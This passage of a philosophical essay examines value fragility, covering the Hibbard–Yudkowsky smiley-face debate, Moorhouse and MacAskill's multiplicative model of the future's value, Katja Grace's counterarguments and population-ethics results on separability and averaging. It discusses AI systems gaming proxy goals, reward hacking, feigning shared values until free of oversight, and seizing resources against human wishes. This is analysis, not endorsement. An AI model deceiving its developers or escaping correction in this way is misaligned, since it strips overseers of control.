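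Forethought thinks that even a small risk of extortion could remove much of the expected value of a future in which groups bargain, especially on views that give bad things more weight than good ones. Extortion could do harm even if nobody carried out a threat, because people with better values may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to those who do. A legal system might prevent this, but Forethought isn't confident that every group would agree to one or that it would last.

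## The fear of an AI that maximizes too simple a goal

Many writers on AI safety worry that a machine with too simple a goal will take control before anyone can bargain with it. Their standard examples of the result include hedonium and a galaxy full of smiley faces.

### Hibbard's machines and Yudkowsky's smiley faces

The smiley faces come from a long argument between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hibbard (2001) proposed giving machines an innate love of all humans in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the journal *Computer Graphics*. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this learned ability into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness reinforced the machines' behavior and unhappiness discouraged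 it.

Yudkowsky objected in a May 2003 message, quoted in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy this goal too, and that the AI would seem to work until it could replace people with them. By 2006 he was using a simpler example, asking whether such an AI would tile the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006) replied that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer of human expressions more accurate than any person, and that such pictures would certainly not fool it. He also complained that Yudkowsky had confused his idea with a kind of neural network that Hibbard had never proposed using. Yudkowsky had told a story, possibly a legend, about one such network, which the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. It passed its designers' tests but did no better than chance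 in the army's, because the designers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is easier than knowing whether they belong in the same category. An AI could detect every difference between a smiling child and a molecular smiley face and still count both as smiles. People do something similar when they say the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. If the training examples include smiles, frowns, cats and boats but no molecular faces, they fit a rule that counts molecular faces as smiles as well as one that doesn't.

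A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ forms, and each way of dividing those forms into smiles and everything else is a different rule. Any set of examples that people could collect would fit an astronomical number of these rules. The AI's choice among them depends on how it generalizes, and Hibbard in effect assumed that it would generalize as he did.

Yudkowsky then supposed that Hibbard got his perfect recognizer. An AI that wanted as many human smiles as possible could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. While it was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so nobody would see anything wrong. A commenter on the essay added that the programmers' smiles would be trivial next to what the AI could produce later, so its main reason for behaving well would be to trick them.

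In 2004 Hibbard changed his proposal so that human expressions of agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky thought the new version had the same problem, because the AI could then mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying yes.

Hibbard's prediction about recognition has held up well. Current AI systems can easily tell a cartoon smile from a happy person. But better recognition doesn't help with the permanent smiles, because those would be real smiles on human faces. For that, the machine has to learn what people value, and Hibbard thought it could. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he argued to Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute that people are good at learning the values of those they have been close to for a long time, so much more intelligent machines should be able to do it as well.

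Hibbard evidently no longer defended everything in his original column. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, an index of his writings, lists a September 2012 piece called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column." That December, his paper on avoiding unintended AI behavior won a safety prize from the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked.

### A proxy, a single good and a missing value

An AI that filled a galaxy with smiley faces would have maximized a proxy, a measurable sign that usually accompanies something good. The good itself would be missing, because the galaxy would contain nobody. Hedonium would contain real pleasure, provided the AI understood pleasure correctly, but nothing else that people care about. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes a mind that comes much closer to human values and lacks just one of them.

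| What the AI maximizes | What it makes | How a hedonist would rate the result |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of happiness | Smiley faces | Worthless |
| Pleasure | Hedonium | The best possible |
| Human values except boredom | One superb experience, replayed forever | Very good, if the experience is pleasant enough |

These failures need different remedies. Developers could prevent the smiley faces by finding a better way to identify happiness. The same improvement would only make an AI more effective at producing hedonium, so developers who didn't want hedonium would have to change its goal. The third AI's developers might have a nearly perfect list of values, but they would need to notice what was missing from it.

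Yudkowsky uses "boredom" to mean the desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind without it would find a single highly optimized experience and replay it as widely and for as long as it could. That experience could be more complex than Bostrom's stripped-down hedonium. If the mind still cared about friendship and discovery, each replay might need a whole community of people about to discover something.

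Yudkowsky gives two more examples. A mind might value the feelings people enjoy but not the events those feelings are about. It would feel that it had found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without doing either. Another mind might value everything except subjective experience, and make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

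Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind would not necessarily come to dislike repetition. Exploring is useful, but most maximizers would explore only for as long as it helped them achieve their goal. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a quirk that evolution gave us. A maximizer also would not notice that its values were mistaken and fix them, because it would judge any proposed change by the values it already had.

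Yudkowsky would welcome a future that doesn't look human, such as a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures and projects he couldn't understand. *In Praise of Boredom*, which he wrote 11 days earlier, lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the top three things whose loss would destroy most of the future's expected value, and adds that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only these three. But he claims that even a strange civilization we would like won't appear unless something with values like ours steers toward it.

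However, the boredom example supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. He writes that losing a single dimension of value can make the future "null." That is plainly true if the missing dimension is consciousness. But if one superb experience is good, anyone who thinks a universe of copies is worth nothing has to explain why the later copies add so little. Such a universe could fall far short of the best feasible future and still be much better than the world today.

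### Putting numbers on fragility

Moorhouse and MacAskill defend the more modest claim that most futures fall far short of the best one. In Forethought's essay on eutopia, they use gambles to measure a future's value on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. A future has a value of 0.3 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

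They suggest that the value of the future could be several fairly independent factors multiplied together, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future could then score badly if its beings were happy and free but all clones, or happy and diverse but engineered to be drones.

Small shortfalls compound quickly when factors are multiplied. If each of ten factors reaches 0.8, the value of the future is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of the maximum. A single very low factor can reduce the value just as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of six factors at 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

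In their toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1, so every additional factor halves the expected value. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03. Half of all futures have a value below 0.01, and even a future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of only about 0.48.

These results depend heavily on the factors being independent. A civilization wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be good at protecting freedom and variety. If all five factors always had the same value, the expected product would be 1/6, more than five times as high. The results also depend on the number of separate factors, which nobody knows. Five factors at 0.8 give 33%, while 20 give about 1%.

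Multiplying the factors also implies an attitude to risk. If we take the tenth root of a product of ten factors, futures stay in the same order and a future with any factor at 0 still scores 0, but a future with every factor at 0.8 scores 0.8 instead of 0.11. To choose between these scales, we have to ask which gambles we would accept. On the original scale, we should trade the future with every factor at 0.8 for a 12% chance of the best future and an 88% chance of extinction, whereas on the new scale we should refuse unless the chance of the best future is above 80%.

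Many people would find the first gamble reckless. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, given how they measure value. Someone who prefers the tenth root can still agree with Yudkowsky that losing one essential value would ruin everything, without agreeing that many small imperfections would.

A product of positive numbers is always positive, so the model also rates every possible future as better than extinction, even a galaxy of dolorium or trillions of digital workers who suffer constantly. Allowing negative factors doesn't fix this, because two factors of −0.5 multiply to +0.25. Measuring the bad things separately and subtracting them would be better. If the good things in a future came to 0.11 and the bad things to 0.2, its value would be −0.09, and giving that civilization more galaxies might make the total worse.

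Moorhouse and MacAskill do consider bad things elsewhere in the essay. One view they examine limits how much good things can add and sets a separate, equal limit on how much bad things can subtract. If a wonderful society around one star gets at least halfway to the upper limit, a civilization around 10²² stars could get almost all the way there. But if one part in 10²² of that civilization were bad, that would be a whole star system's worth, enough to subtract at least half of the maximum. The view would therefore require a future with almost no suffering, even though it had seemed easy to satisfy.

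Their other main argument is that value-efficiency probably has a fat tail. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to use a galaxy, and the second best is worth half as much as the best, the third best a third as much, and so on. Only two of the 1,000 would be worth at least half as much as the best. If the values instead followed a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best use would be worth around 150, and about 95% of the others would be worth at least half that.

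Besides the survey of intense experiences, Moorhouse and MacAskill cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. They doubt he would have made the trade, but they think more complex minds might be capable of experiences far beyond his.

Even if only two uses in 1,000 are good enough, a civilization's chance of finding one could be higher than 0.2%, because people who wanted to do as much good as possible would look for one. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave this out at first because they want to know how rare such uses are before asking whether anyone will look for them. An AI that cared only about smiley faces would have no reason to look.

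Where the target lies depends on what is valuable. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. Someone who values autonomy and growth in themselves would say this future loses almost everything of value, while a hedonist would say a civilization of artists, scholars and friends might lose just as much. Supporters of hedonium therefore have as much reason as their critics to worry about fragility.

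### Grace's missing noses

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that machines would make the kind of mistake Yudkowsky describes. She points out that his examples set one component of human values to zero. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet programs that learn from photographs almost never generate faces without noses. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose, but a system that learned from a great deal of data would be more likely to get everything slightly wrong.

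Grace can't think of a slight difference in values that would be disastrous. An AI might have a slightly different concept of justice, or care a little more about satisfaction relative to joy. People already differ this much from one another, and one person might reach different values depending on how their reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that range, the future it chose might be no worse than one that other humans chose.

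Even a tiny edge in value-efficiency determines what fills the universe, but choosing the wrong pattern may lose little value, so the budget argument need not count against her. Suppose one pattern yields 3.03 units of joy per unit of resources, and another yields 3 units of satisfaction. If joy and satisfaction are equally valuable but the AI counts satisfaction as worth 2% more, it will choose the second pattern everywhere. The universe will look completely different but have only 1% less value.

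More generally, if the AI's estimate of every pattern's value is within 10% of the truth, the pattern it rates highest must be worth at least 82% (0.9/1.1) as much as the best one, however powerful the AI is. Grace is right that errors of this kind are harmless on an additive view.

An AI's goal can be nearly right about almost every pattern and still be dangerous if it greatly overvalues one. Suppose an AI can choose among a million patterns and rates all but one correctly. It rates the last one, a molecular smiley face, as worth a thousand times as much as any of the others, though it is worth nothing. An AI that picked patterns at random would choose the smiley face about once in a million tries, but a maximizer will choose it every time.

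Grace's face generators produce typical examples of what they have learned, so their success doesn't settle how a maximizer would behave. A closer comparison would be searching for the image that a face detector rates highest. Unconstrained searches for images that strongly activate parts of an image classifier often produce noisy patterns that mean little to a person. An AI that used its learned idea of a good future to select the highest-scoring future might find something similar. How likely this is depends on how reliable its judgment is about things unlike those in its training, and on whether it keeps learning and asks for help when it finds something strange.

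In Forethought's 2026 replies to readers, MacAskill reads Grace as saying that specifying something better than the endless replay doesn't seem very hard. He replies that if the Saturation View is right, doing better than the replay would still leave us far from the best future. On that view, even a great variety of joyful lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all were recognizably human and none resembled an alien or an AI. Grace, however, was asking whether an AI that learned our values imperfectly would cause a disaster. MacAskill's reply doesn't refute her, because it would be strange to call a galaxy of varied and joyful people a disaster.

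### Whether trained systems maximize a goal

Yudkowsky's mind without boredom is a perfect maximizer. Grace notes that no physical system can be one, because the calculation is intractable. Real systems vary in how close they come. A thermostat pushes a room toward 68 degrees without searching for new ways to do it. A system that pursued the same goal much further might renovate the house, buy research and eventually build a mining empire to keep the room at 68.

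Many useful systems could remain fairly unambitious. Grace imagines a household robot built from a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might reliably tidy the house without looking for other ways to make houses tidy or for ways to improve itself. She calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents." She expects customers to prefer them if stronger maximizers cause damage, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

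A common reply is that an agent with inconsistent preferences loses out by its own standards, so it has a reason to become more consistent and will eventually behave like a maximizer. Grace accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it always produces a maximizer. An agent with circular preferences among apples, oranges and pears could change its mind about oranges and have preferences that are just as circular. Researchers would have to measure whether real systems become more consistent, and how quickly.

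Events since 2022 have weakened part of her case. In one of her hopeful scenarios, most demand is for systems that turn an input into an output, such as a question into an answer. AI agents now carry out long projects with little supervision, so there is a market for systems that pursue goals. These agents also sometimes raise their scores in unintended ways, which developers call reward hacking.

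Neither fact shows that an agent has a single goal it would pursue everywhere. An agent that works all night on a program and stops when the program passes its tests isn't trying to maximize the number of working programs in the universe. Grace describes systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They plan and forecast, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate shoppers' brains, because nobody designed them to do that. A capable agent could be like this, but anyone relying on it would want evidence that it would still behave that way with much more power.

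Since Yudkowsky's essays, language models have also learned a great deal about human values from human writing. If you ask one whether wiring people's faces into smiles would make them happy, it will almost certainly answer no. This supports Hibbard's view that intelligent machines could learn such distinctions, and it makes the tank story a poor guide to what today's systems understand.

But an AI can know what people want without wanting it. Yudkowsky's argument in *Value is Fragile* allows for this, because a paperclip maximizer that understood human values perfectly would still make paperclips. Knowing our values helps only if training makes the AI act on them. Grace acknowledges that training might instead produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to share its developers' values until it is free to act on its own. Its real values could then be almost anything, and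 her argument about small errors wouldn't apply.

However, an AI may not need a complete theory of value to avoid the worst outcomes. A good human assistant can help you without knowing everything you care about, because they can ask before doing anything drastic. An AI that reliably did the same would check with people before converting a planet into anything, even if its idea of happiness were confused. People could still approve the wrong thing, but a mistake in the AI's values would no longer determine the outcome by itself.

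### From a wrong goal to a universe of hedonium

For an AI to fill the universe with hedonium against our wishes, it would have to be a strong maximizer, control most of the available resources, and have an error in its goal that optimization makes worse.

A strong maximizer wouldn't necessarily try to acquire the universe's resources. Grace gives the example of someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game, and so has no reason to spend that time gathering resources to become a better player. An AI whose goal ended at midnight would be in a similar position. So would one that could achieve nearly all of its goal with a single solar system, although it might still take more to gain the last fraction of a percent.

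If an AI does always have a use for more resources, it will come into conflict with almost anyone who wants them for something else. In another of Grace's examples, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if there isn't enough energy to finish both projects, each has a reason to take the other's share. The goals of people who want forests and an AI that wants hedonium are much less compatible than these.

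An AI that wants those resources may not be able to get them. If people can retrain the AI or switch it off, or if many AIs with different goals keep one another in check, a bad goal might cause harm without determining the whole future. Several AIs could still divide the universe among themselves and leave us with nothing, so having more than one is reassuring only if some of them care about us or need our cooperation.

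The error in the goal could be very hard to notice at first. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that the main theories of well-being have fairly similar practical implications today, because health, money and education help people according to all of them. An AI whose only goal was pleasure would, if it ran a hospital, treat pain, depression and loneliness, and someone who valued friendship for its own sake would approve of nearly everything it did. If the same AI could redesign minds and rearrange galaxies, it could produce more pleasure in other ways and would have no reason to keep caring for the patients.

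## Whether supporters and critics both assume that value adds up

Someone who wants to fill the universe with hedonium and someone who would rather fill it with copies of a flourishing planet disagree about what is valuable, but both multiply the value of one copy by the number of copies. A critic who rejects hedonium because it contains no friendship or art may still have to accept endless repetition of something else. To tell objections to hedonium from objections to repetition, we need to know exactly what it means for value to add up.

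### Additivity and separability

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define two properties of theories that rank worlds by how many people there are at each level of welfare. Write X + Z for a world that contains everyone in X and everyone in Z. A ranking is separable if, for any populations X, Y and Z,

X + Z is better than Y + Z if and only if X is better than Y.

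Z is the background population, the people who fare the same whichever option we choose. If a ranking is separable, we can ignore them.

A ranking is additive if some function f gives each life a value that depends only on its welfare w, and the better of two worlds is always the one with the larger sum

f(w₁) + f(w₂) + f(w₃) + …

For a total utilitarian, f(w) = w. We can extend both definitions to critics who care about more than welfare by letting f depend on other features of a life, such as whether it contains friends. We can also apply them to planets or whole civilizations instead of lives.

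Every additive ranking is separable, because including Z changes both sums by the same amount. But a ranking can be separable without being additive. Suppose you compare worlds of equal size by looking at the worst-off person in each, then at the second worst-off if they tie, and so on. People who are equally well off in both worlds never affect the result, so the ranking is separable. It isn't additive, because no gain to the better-off, however large, can outweigh even the smallest loss to the worst-off.

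### What separability leaves

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, imagine a parent whose disabled child will have a lifetime welfare of 0 without extra resources. If the parent spends those resources on the child, the parent's welfare will be 6 and the child's 5. If the parent instead has a second child and spends the resources on that child, the parent's welfare will be 6, the disabled child's 0 and the second child's 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead and whose welfare is the same either way.

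A total utilitarian compares 11 with 12 and favors having the second child, whatever Euclid's life was like. An average utilitarian's choice depends on Euclid's welfare. If it was 4, average welfare is 5 with one child and 4 with two, so having one is better. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so having two is better.

Blackorby and his coauthors think that neither Euclid's welfare nor his existence should make a difference. They call this requirement existence independence, and it amounts to separability. They combine it with four other axioms:

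- If the same people exist in two worlds, and the first is better for someone and worse for nobody, the first world is better.
- For a fixed set of people, tiny changes in welfare never cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
- It makes no difference who has which level of welfare.
- For every world there is a critical level, a level of welfare at which an extra person would make the world neither better nor worse.

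The only rankings that satisfy all five axioms are those that add up g(w) − g(c) for every person, where g is a continuous, increasing function and c is a fixed critical level.

The critical level must be the same for every world. Suppose that adding someone with welfare c to a particular world leaves it exactly as good as before. Everyone else fares the same with or without the newcomer, so by existence independence they can't affect the comparison. Replacing them with any other population would therefore leave the critical level at c.

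If g(w) is just w and c is 0, the ranking is total utilitarianism. A higher c gives critical-level utilitarianism, on which adding someone whose welfare is positive but below c makes the world worse. If g gives more weight to gains for the badly off, the ranking is prioritarian. Forethought's paper on the Saturation View says the theorem leaves only critical-level views, with total utilitarianism as a special case, but that is accurate only if "critical-level" also covers priority-weighted sums. To rule those sums out, Blackorby and colleagues need the further axiom that a gain of a given size is equally good whoever receives it.

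The argument can also start from people in the past. In *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) had already reached the same family of rankings using an axiom they called independence of the utilities of the dead.

Every ranking in this family would repeat one pattern, but not the same one. Take the earlier model in which a mind with welfare *u* costs 100 + *u*² units of resources, and a budget of 10,000 units:

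| Ranking | What a mind with welfare *u* adds | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | *u* | 50 minds at 10 |
| Priority-weighted | √*u* | 75 minds at about 5.8 |
| Critical level of 5 | *u* − 5 | 28 minds at about 16 |

On a critical-level view, it also matters where one life ends and the next begins. A mind that exists for one blissful second may not have enough welfare to reach the critical level. A galaxy of such minds would then be worse than an empty one, but the same seconds joined into a few very long lives could be excellent.

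Separability makes it hard to avoid unwelcome conclusions. A total utilitarian must accept that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of barely happy people would be better, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. A positive critical level avoids this, but then a large enough population of people with mildly good lives is worse than a small population of people who suffer. Blackorby and colleagues prove that no ranking avoids both results if it satisfies their basic axioms, ignores the welfare of unaffected people and never favors adding people whose lives aren't worth living. They would rather accept the second result than let the welfare of unaffected people, such as Euclid, influence the ranking.

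### Ancient Egyptians and distant aliens

The usual argument for separability has a similar form. Average utilitarianism implies that whether it is good to have a child can depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which seems absurd. A child with a welfare of 5 raises the average if everyone else who ever lives averages 4, but lowers it if they average 6. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, trace this objection to Jeff McMahan in 1981 and the Egyptian example to Parfit in 1984.

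Blackorby and colleagues imagine a similar case in the future, in which a group of people settle a planet around a distant star and lose contact with Earth for good. When the colonists face an important decision, it seems that they should be able to consider only those it affects. They also have a practical reason to want this, because they cannot find out how many people live on Earth or how those people are doing. Anyone deciding what to do with a galaxy would face the same problem on a larger scale, since most of the universe is out of sight.

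However, these examples may not support full separability. Tarsney and colleagues point out that some people think inequality is bad only between people with certain relationships, such as membership in the same political community. On that view, your neighbors' welfare could affect whether it is good to have a child who would be much worse off than they are. Considering your neighbors doesn't seem absurd in the way that consulting Egyptologists about the decision does.

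The force of the objection therefore depends on which relationships make other people's lives relevant, and being born at the same time is evidently not the right one. Tarsney and his coauthors consider a theory that averages welfare within each generation and then adds up the averages. Under this theory, the Egyptians no longer matter to us, but they would still matter to an ancient Mesoamerican who was deciding whether to have a child and had no way of knowing that Egypt existed. If insects count too, a couple today might have a reason to avoid conceiving in a year when cicadas hatch, because their happy child would raise the average of a smaller generation more.

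Similarity may be a better candidate. In Forethought's paper, MacAskill supposes that trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, and finds it natural to think that this would be relevant to whether we should make another replica or something new. A reader of Forethought's summary whose identical twin has led an eerily similar life asks whether this means he has less moral worth than other people.

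Someone who wants a varied universe and also wants to ignore distant strangers must give up one of these intuitions. A commenter on Forethought's replies is more reluctant to give up a general principle like separability than a judgment about a particular case like monoculture. MacAskill instead keeps the judgment against monoculture and gives up separability. His position is consistent, but he can't use the example of the Egyptians against average utilitarians without explaining why similarity between lives is relevant when sharing a universe is not.

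### Testing the arguments

Suppose you can have either a thousand copies of the civilization you most admire or a thousand civilizations that differ from one another in almost every way, each 1% less good on its own. People who add up value across civilizations will choose the copies, whatever they value within each one.

The supporter of hedonium adds up value across blissful minds, although the argument from Pareto and Anonymity doesn't need this step.

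Many critics say that hedonium is the wrong pattern because pleasure isn't the only good. This is a serious objection to hedonism, but a critic who makes it may have no objection to tiling the universe with copies of a better pattern. Suppose a critic thinks that a mind containing only bliss is worth 0.01 per unit of resources, while a civilization with science, love and music is worth 3. If value adds up and there is room for a thousand such civilizations, the critic should make a thousand exact copies of one, because replacing 999 of them with different civilizations worth 2.97 per unit would lower the total by almost 1%.

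In Forethought's essay on eutopia, Moorhouse and MacAskill multiply factors such as happiness and diversity, but this approach can still favor copying. If we calculate the product for each planet and then add up the results, the best future could be endless copies of one diverse planet. Multiplying discourages copying only if we measure diversity across the whole future.

Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom, from "Value is Fragile", is ambiguous in the same way. If boredom is a person's wish not to repeat their own days, we could satisfy it by copying someone who does something new every day, since the trillionth copy would be no more bored than the first. To object to the copies, Yudkowsky would need to say that the universe as a whole shouldn't repeat itself.

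One of Forethought's readers describes a life that such a maximizer might choose. Life A is long and superbly happy, and includes friendship, romance, sport, scholarship, art and moral effort. The reader dislikes the thought of a universe filled with copies of it but doesn't trust this reaction, because the repeated lives we know from ordinary experience tend to be impoverished, unlike Life A.

Copying Life A would leave out Life B, that of an ascetic who makes only one very specific kind of painting. This omission matters less if only broad categories such as art and friendship count, because Life A already includes them. But if every specialized life adds something, we may end up collecting permutations for the sake of novelty. A critic who wants variety only within each life can accept the copies without answering this question.

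MacAskill's comparison between a varied life and an endlessly repeated moment therefore doesn't establish that lives should differ from one another. He acknowledges in Forethought's replies that people who deny that the boundaries between persons are morally fundamental can take either of two views. They can count every moment of experience as a separate contribution to the total, an approach he takes from the philosopher John Broome and calls "disuniting". Or they can treat all beings as parts of one collective person, whose earlier experiences affect the value of later ones. Someone who evaluates the moments of each life together but counts different lives separately should be content with a universe filled with copies of Life A.

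Other critics argue that the people in a uniform world couldn't have such good lives. In Homogeneity, everyone is a copy of the best-off person. One of Forethought's readers compares this world to an experience machine, a device that gives its user convincing illusions. If the original had a husband and two close friends, the copies' relationships with them must be fake, because the husband and friends don't exist in Homogeneity. If the copies aren't deceived, they know only people exactly like themselves and are probably less happy than the original.

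This is a good objection to copying one person, at least if real relationships are part of welfare. But suppose each person has a welfare of 1 when isolated and 5 when living in a group of five people with different characters. If everyone uses the same amount of resources, the group has a total welfare of 25, while five isolated people have a total of 5. A maximizer would then make as many copies of the group as possible. Everyone would have real friends who differed from them, but the repeated pattern would be a group instead of one person.

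The commenter on Forethought's replies who prefers to keep separability also makes this point, and adds that it is about what welfare depends on. Separability is about how much a given amount of welfare contributes to the value of the world. You can think that nobody flourishes without different companions and still add up everyone's welfare once it is known.

People might also want not to have duplicates. If welfare includes the satisfaction of that desire, duplicating a community makes the people in both copies worse off, even if they never learn of each other. A universe without copies could then have more total welfare. However, a maximizer that could design new people would find it easier to leave out the desire than to avoid making copies.

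Only a critic who values differences between the repeated units themselves rejects additivity at every scale, because choosing a larger unit doesn't solve the problem. Suppose civilizations A and B are worth 10 and 9.9 when nothing else exists. This critic would choose A for an empty universe, but B for one that already contained a million copies of A. The ranking depends on what else exists, so separability fails, and additivity fails with it. We can see this without the theorem. As MacAskill says, a world is varied because some of the things in it differ from others, and a sum of independent values can't include those differences.

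### Uniformity without addition

Rejecting additivity does not by itself lead someone to prefer a varied universe. An average utilitarian also prefers Homogeneity to Variety, by 100 to 95 in the example of the potter, the sailor and the mathematician.

The same is true of a variable-value view, which is a compromise between total and average utilitarianism. The philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced such views in 1983, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng discussed one a few years later. On Ng's version, the value of a world is its average welfare multiplied by a function g, which grows with the population, but more and more slowly, toward a limit. In one example from Blackorby and colleagues, g is 1 for one person, 2 for two, 2.6 for three and 3 for any larger population. Variety is then worth 95 × 2.6 = 247, and Homogeneity 100 × 2.6 = 260.

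On Ng's view, later lives add less value than earlier ones. This isn't a way of valuing variety, because the discount depends on how many people there are, not on how similar they are. A fourth person who resembled nobody else would add no more value than a fourth copy of the mathematician with the same welfare.

These views differ from total utilitarianism mainly in how much they favor making more copies. Tarsney and Thomas describe a world of 10 billion people with a welfare of 1 each. We can either raise everyone to 2 or add new people at 1.5. A total utilitarian prefers to add people if we can add more than about 6.7 billion. An average utilitarian never does, because the average would stay below 1.5 however many we added.

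### Fragility without addition

The warning that an AI might ruin the future by maximizing too simple a goal doesn't assume that value adds up. A galaxy of molecular smiley faces is worth nothing whether we add value, average it or combine it some other way. But repeating one good experience forever would waste nearly all of the future's potential value only if later copies added little.

On views on which variety adds value, later copies add little, so fewer possible futures come close to the best one. Suppose there are a thousand very different kinds of good life, and each can contribute at most 1 to the value of the universe, however many people live it. Filling the universe with the best kind then achieves at most 0.1% of the possible total. On an additive view, filling it with the second-best kind might achieve 99%. MacAskill's reply to Grace relies on this difference. Critics who reject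 additivity because they value variety therefore have more reason than a total utilitarian to worry that an AI will settle on one kind of good thing.

### When the rest of the universe is large

Someone who rejects additivity may still have to choose as if value added up. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, with a large enough background population, many non-additive theories rank our options almost the same way additive ones do.

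An average utilitarian is the easiest case. Suppose the background population Z has an average welfare of c. Adding a population X changes the average by

(total welfare of X − c × number of people in X) ÷ (number of people in X + number of people in Z).

The numerator is the value that a critical-level utilitarian with critical level c would give to X. If Z is enormous, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the option with the largest numerator ranks highest.

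Suppose an average utilitarian must choose between creating one ecstatic mind with a welfare of 100 and creating 200 mild minds with a welfare of 1 each. In an empty universe, they would create the ecstatic mind, because average welfare would be 100 rather than 1. If more than 198 beings with an average welfare of 0 already existed, they would create the mild minds instead.

The background also affects how much better one option is than another, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the value of a world is the square root of its total welfare. In an empty universe, adding 100 units of welfare is worth 10 and adding 200 is worth 14.1, only 1.4 times as much. If the rest of the universe already contains 10¹² units, adding 100 raises the value by about 0.00005 and adding 200 raises it by about 0.0001. The second gain is twice the first to within one part in 40 billion, because a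 smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough distance. A 60% chance of adding 200 units is therefore worse than a certain gain of 100 in the empty universe, but better against the large background.

The size of the real background population depends on which beings count, and how much. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that about 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. They assume that at least 10¹¹ mammals were alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals, and a similar calculation for all vertebrates gives at least 5 × 10²⁰. If a mouse counts for a fiftieth of a person, the mammal figure falls to about 10¹⁶. Weighting animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces it to around 10¹³, which is still a thousand times the present human population.

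These numbers can greatly change an average utilitarian's conclusions. Tarsney and Thomas consider 10 billion people today with a welfare of 1, and a future population of 10¹⁷ with a welfare of 2 that will exist only if we avoid a catastrophe. They set the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the average welfare of the background population at 0. Without a background population, reducing the risk by one in a billion is worth giving up about two billionths of everyone's present welfare. With a background population of 10²⁰, it is worth giving up 2% of that welfare, the same as for a critical-level utilitarian.

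But even 10²⁰ animals are few compared with what could fill the reachable universe. Bostrom has estimated that it could hold 10⁵² human-like lives of a hundred years each. Suppose 10¹⁸ animals have lived, with an average welfare of 0, and we can make hedonium minds with a welfare of 3. The first 10¹⁸ minds raise the average to 1.5, and a total of 10²⁰ minds raises it to 2.97. Any further minds could add only another 0.03 between them, so an average utilitarian would have little reason to convert a second galaxy.

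The answer changes if there are many civilizations beyond our reach. Tarsney and Thomas cite evidence that the whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we could ever reach. If life is spread evenly through it, more than 99% of all lives are background, however many we create. An average utilitarian would then value each new galaxy of hedonium almost as much as the last, provided hedonium minds were happier than the average alien. If the aliens' average welfare were 5, an average utilitarian would consider it a mistake to create minds with a welfare of 3. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this alien background than in the animal one, since nobody knows whether the aliens exist.

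Average utilitarians could avoid all this by counting only people who live in the part of the future they can affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that two people who accept this rule can end up working against each other. Suppose Ann can create either one person with a welfare of 0, who will die before Ben chooses, or one person with a welfare of −1, who will live later. Ben can then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that person and creates the one at 6, which gives an average of 3 from Ann's point of view. If she creates the person at −1, Ben creates the three at 5, because that gives an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5. Ann therefore chooses the person at −1, even though both she and Ben would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

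Those who do count everyone are open to manipulation. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that people in the Milky Way are average utilitarians and people in the Andromeda galaxy are total utilitarians. The Andromedans could create a vast number of small animals with almost no welfare and send proof to the Milky Way. Its inhabitants would then have to act much like total utilitarians. Tarsney and Thomas don't put much weight on this, since nearly everyone is open to some kind of exploitation.

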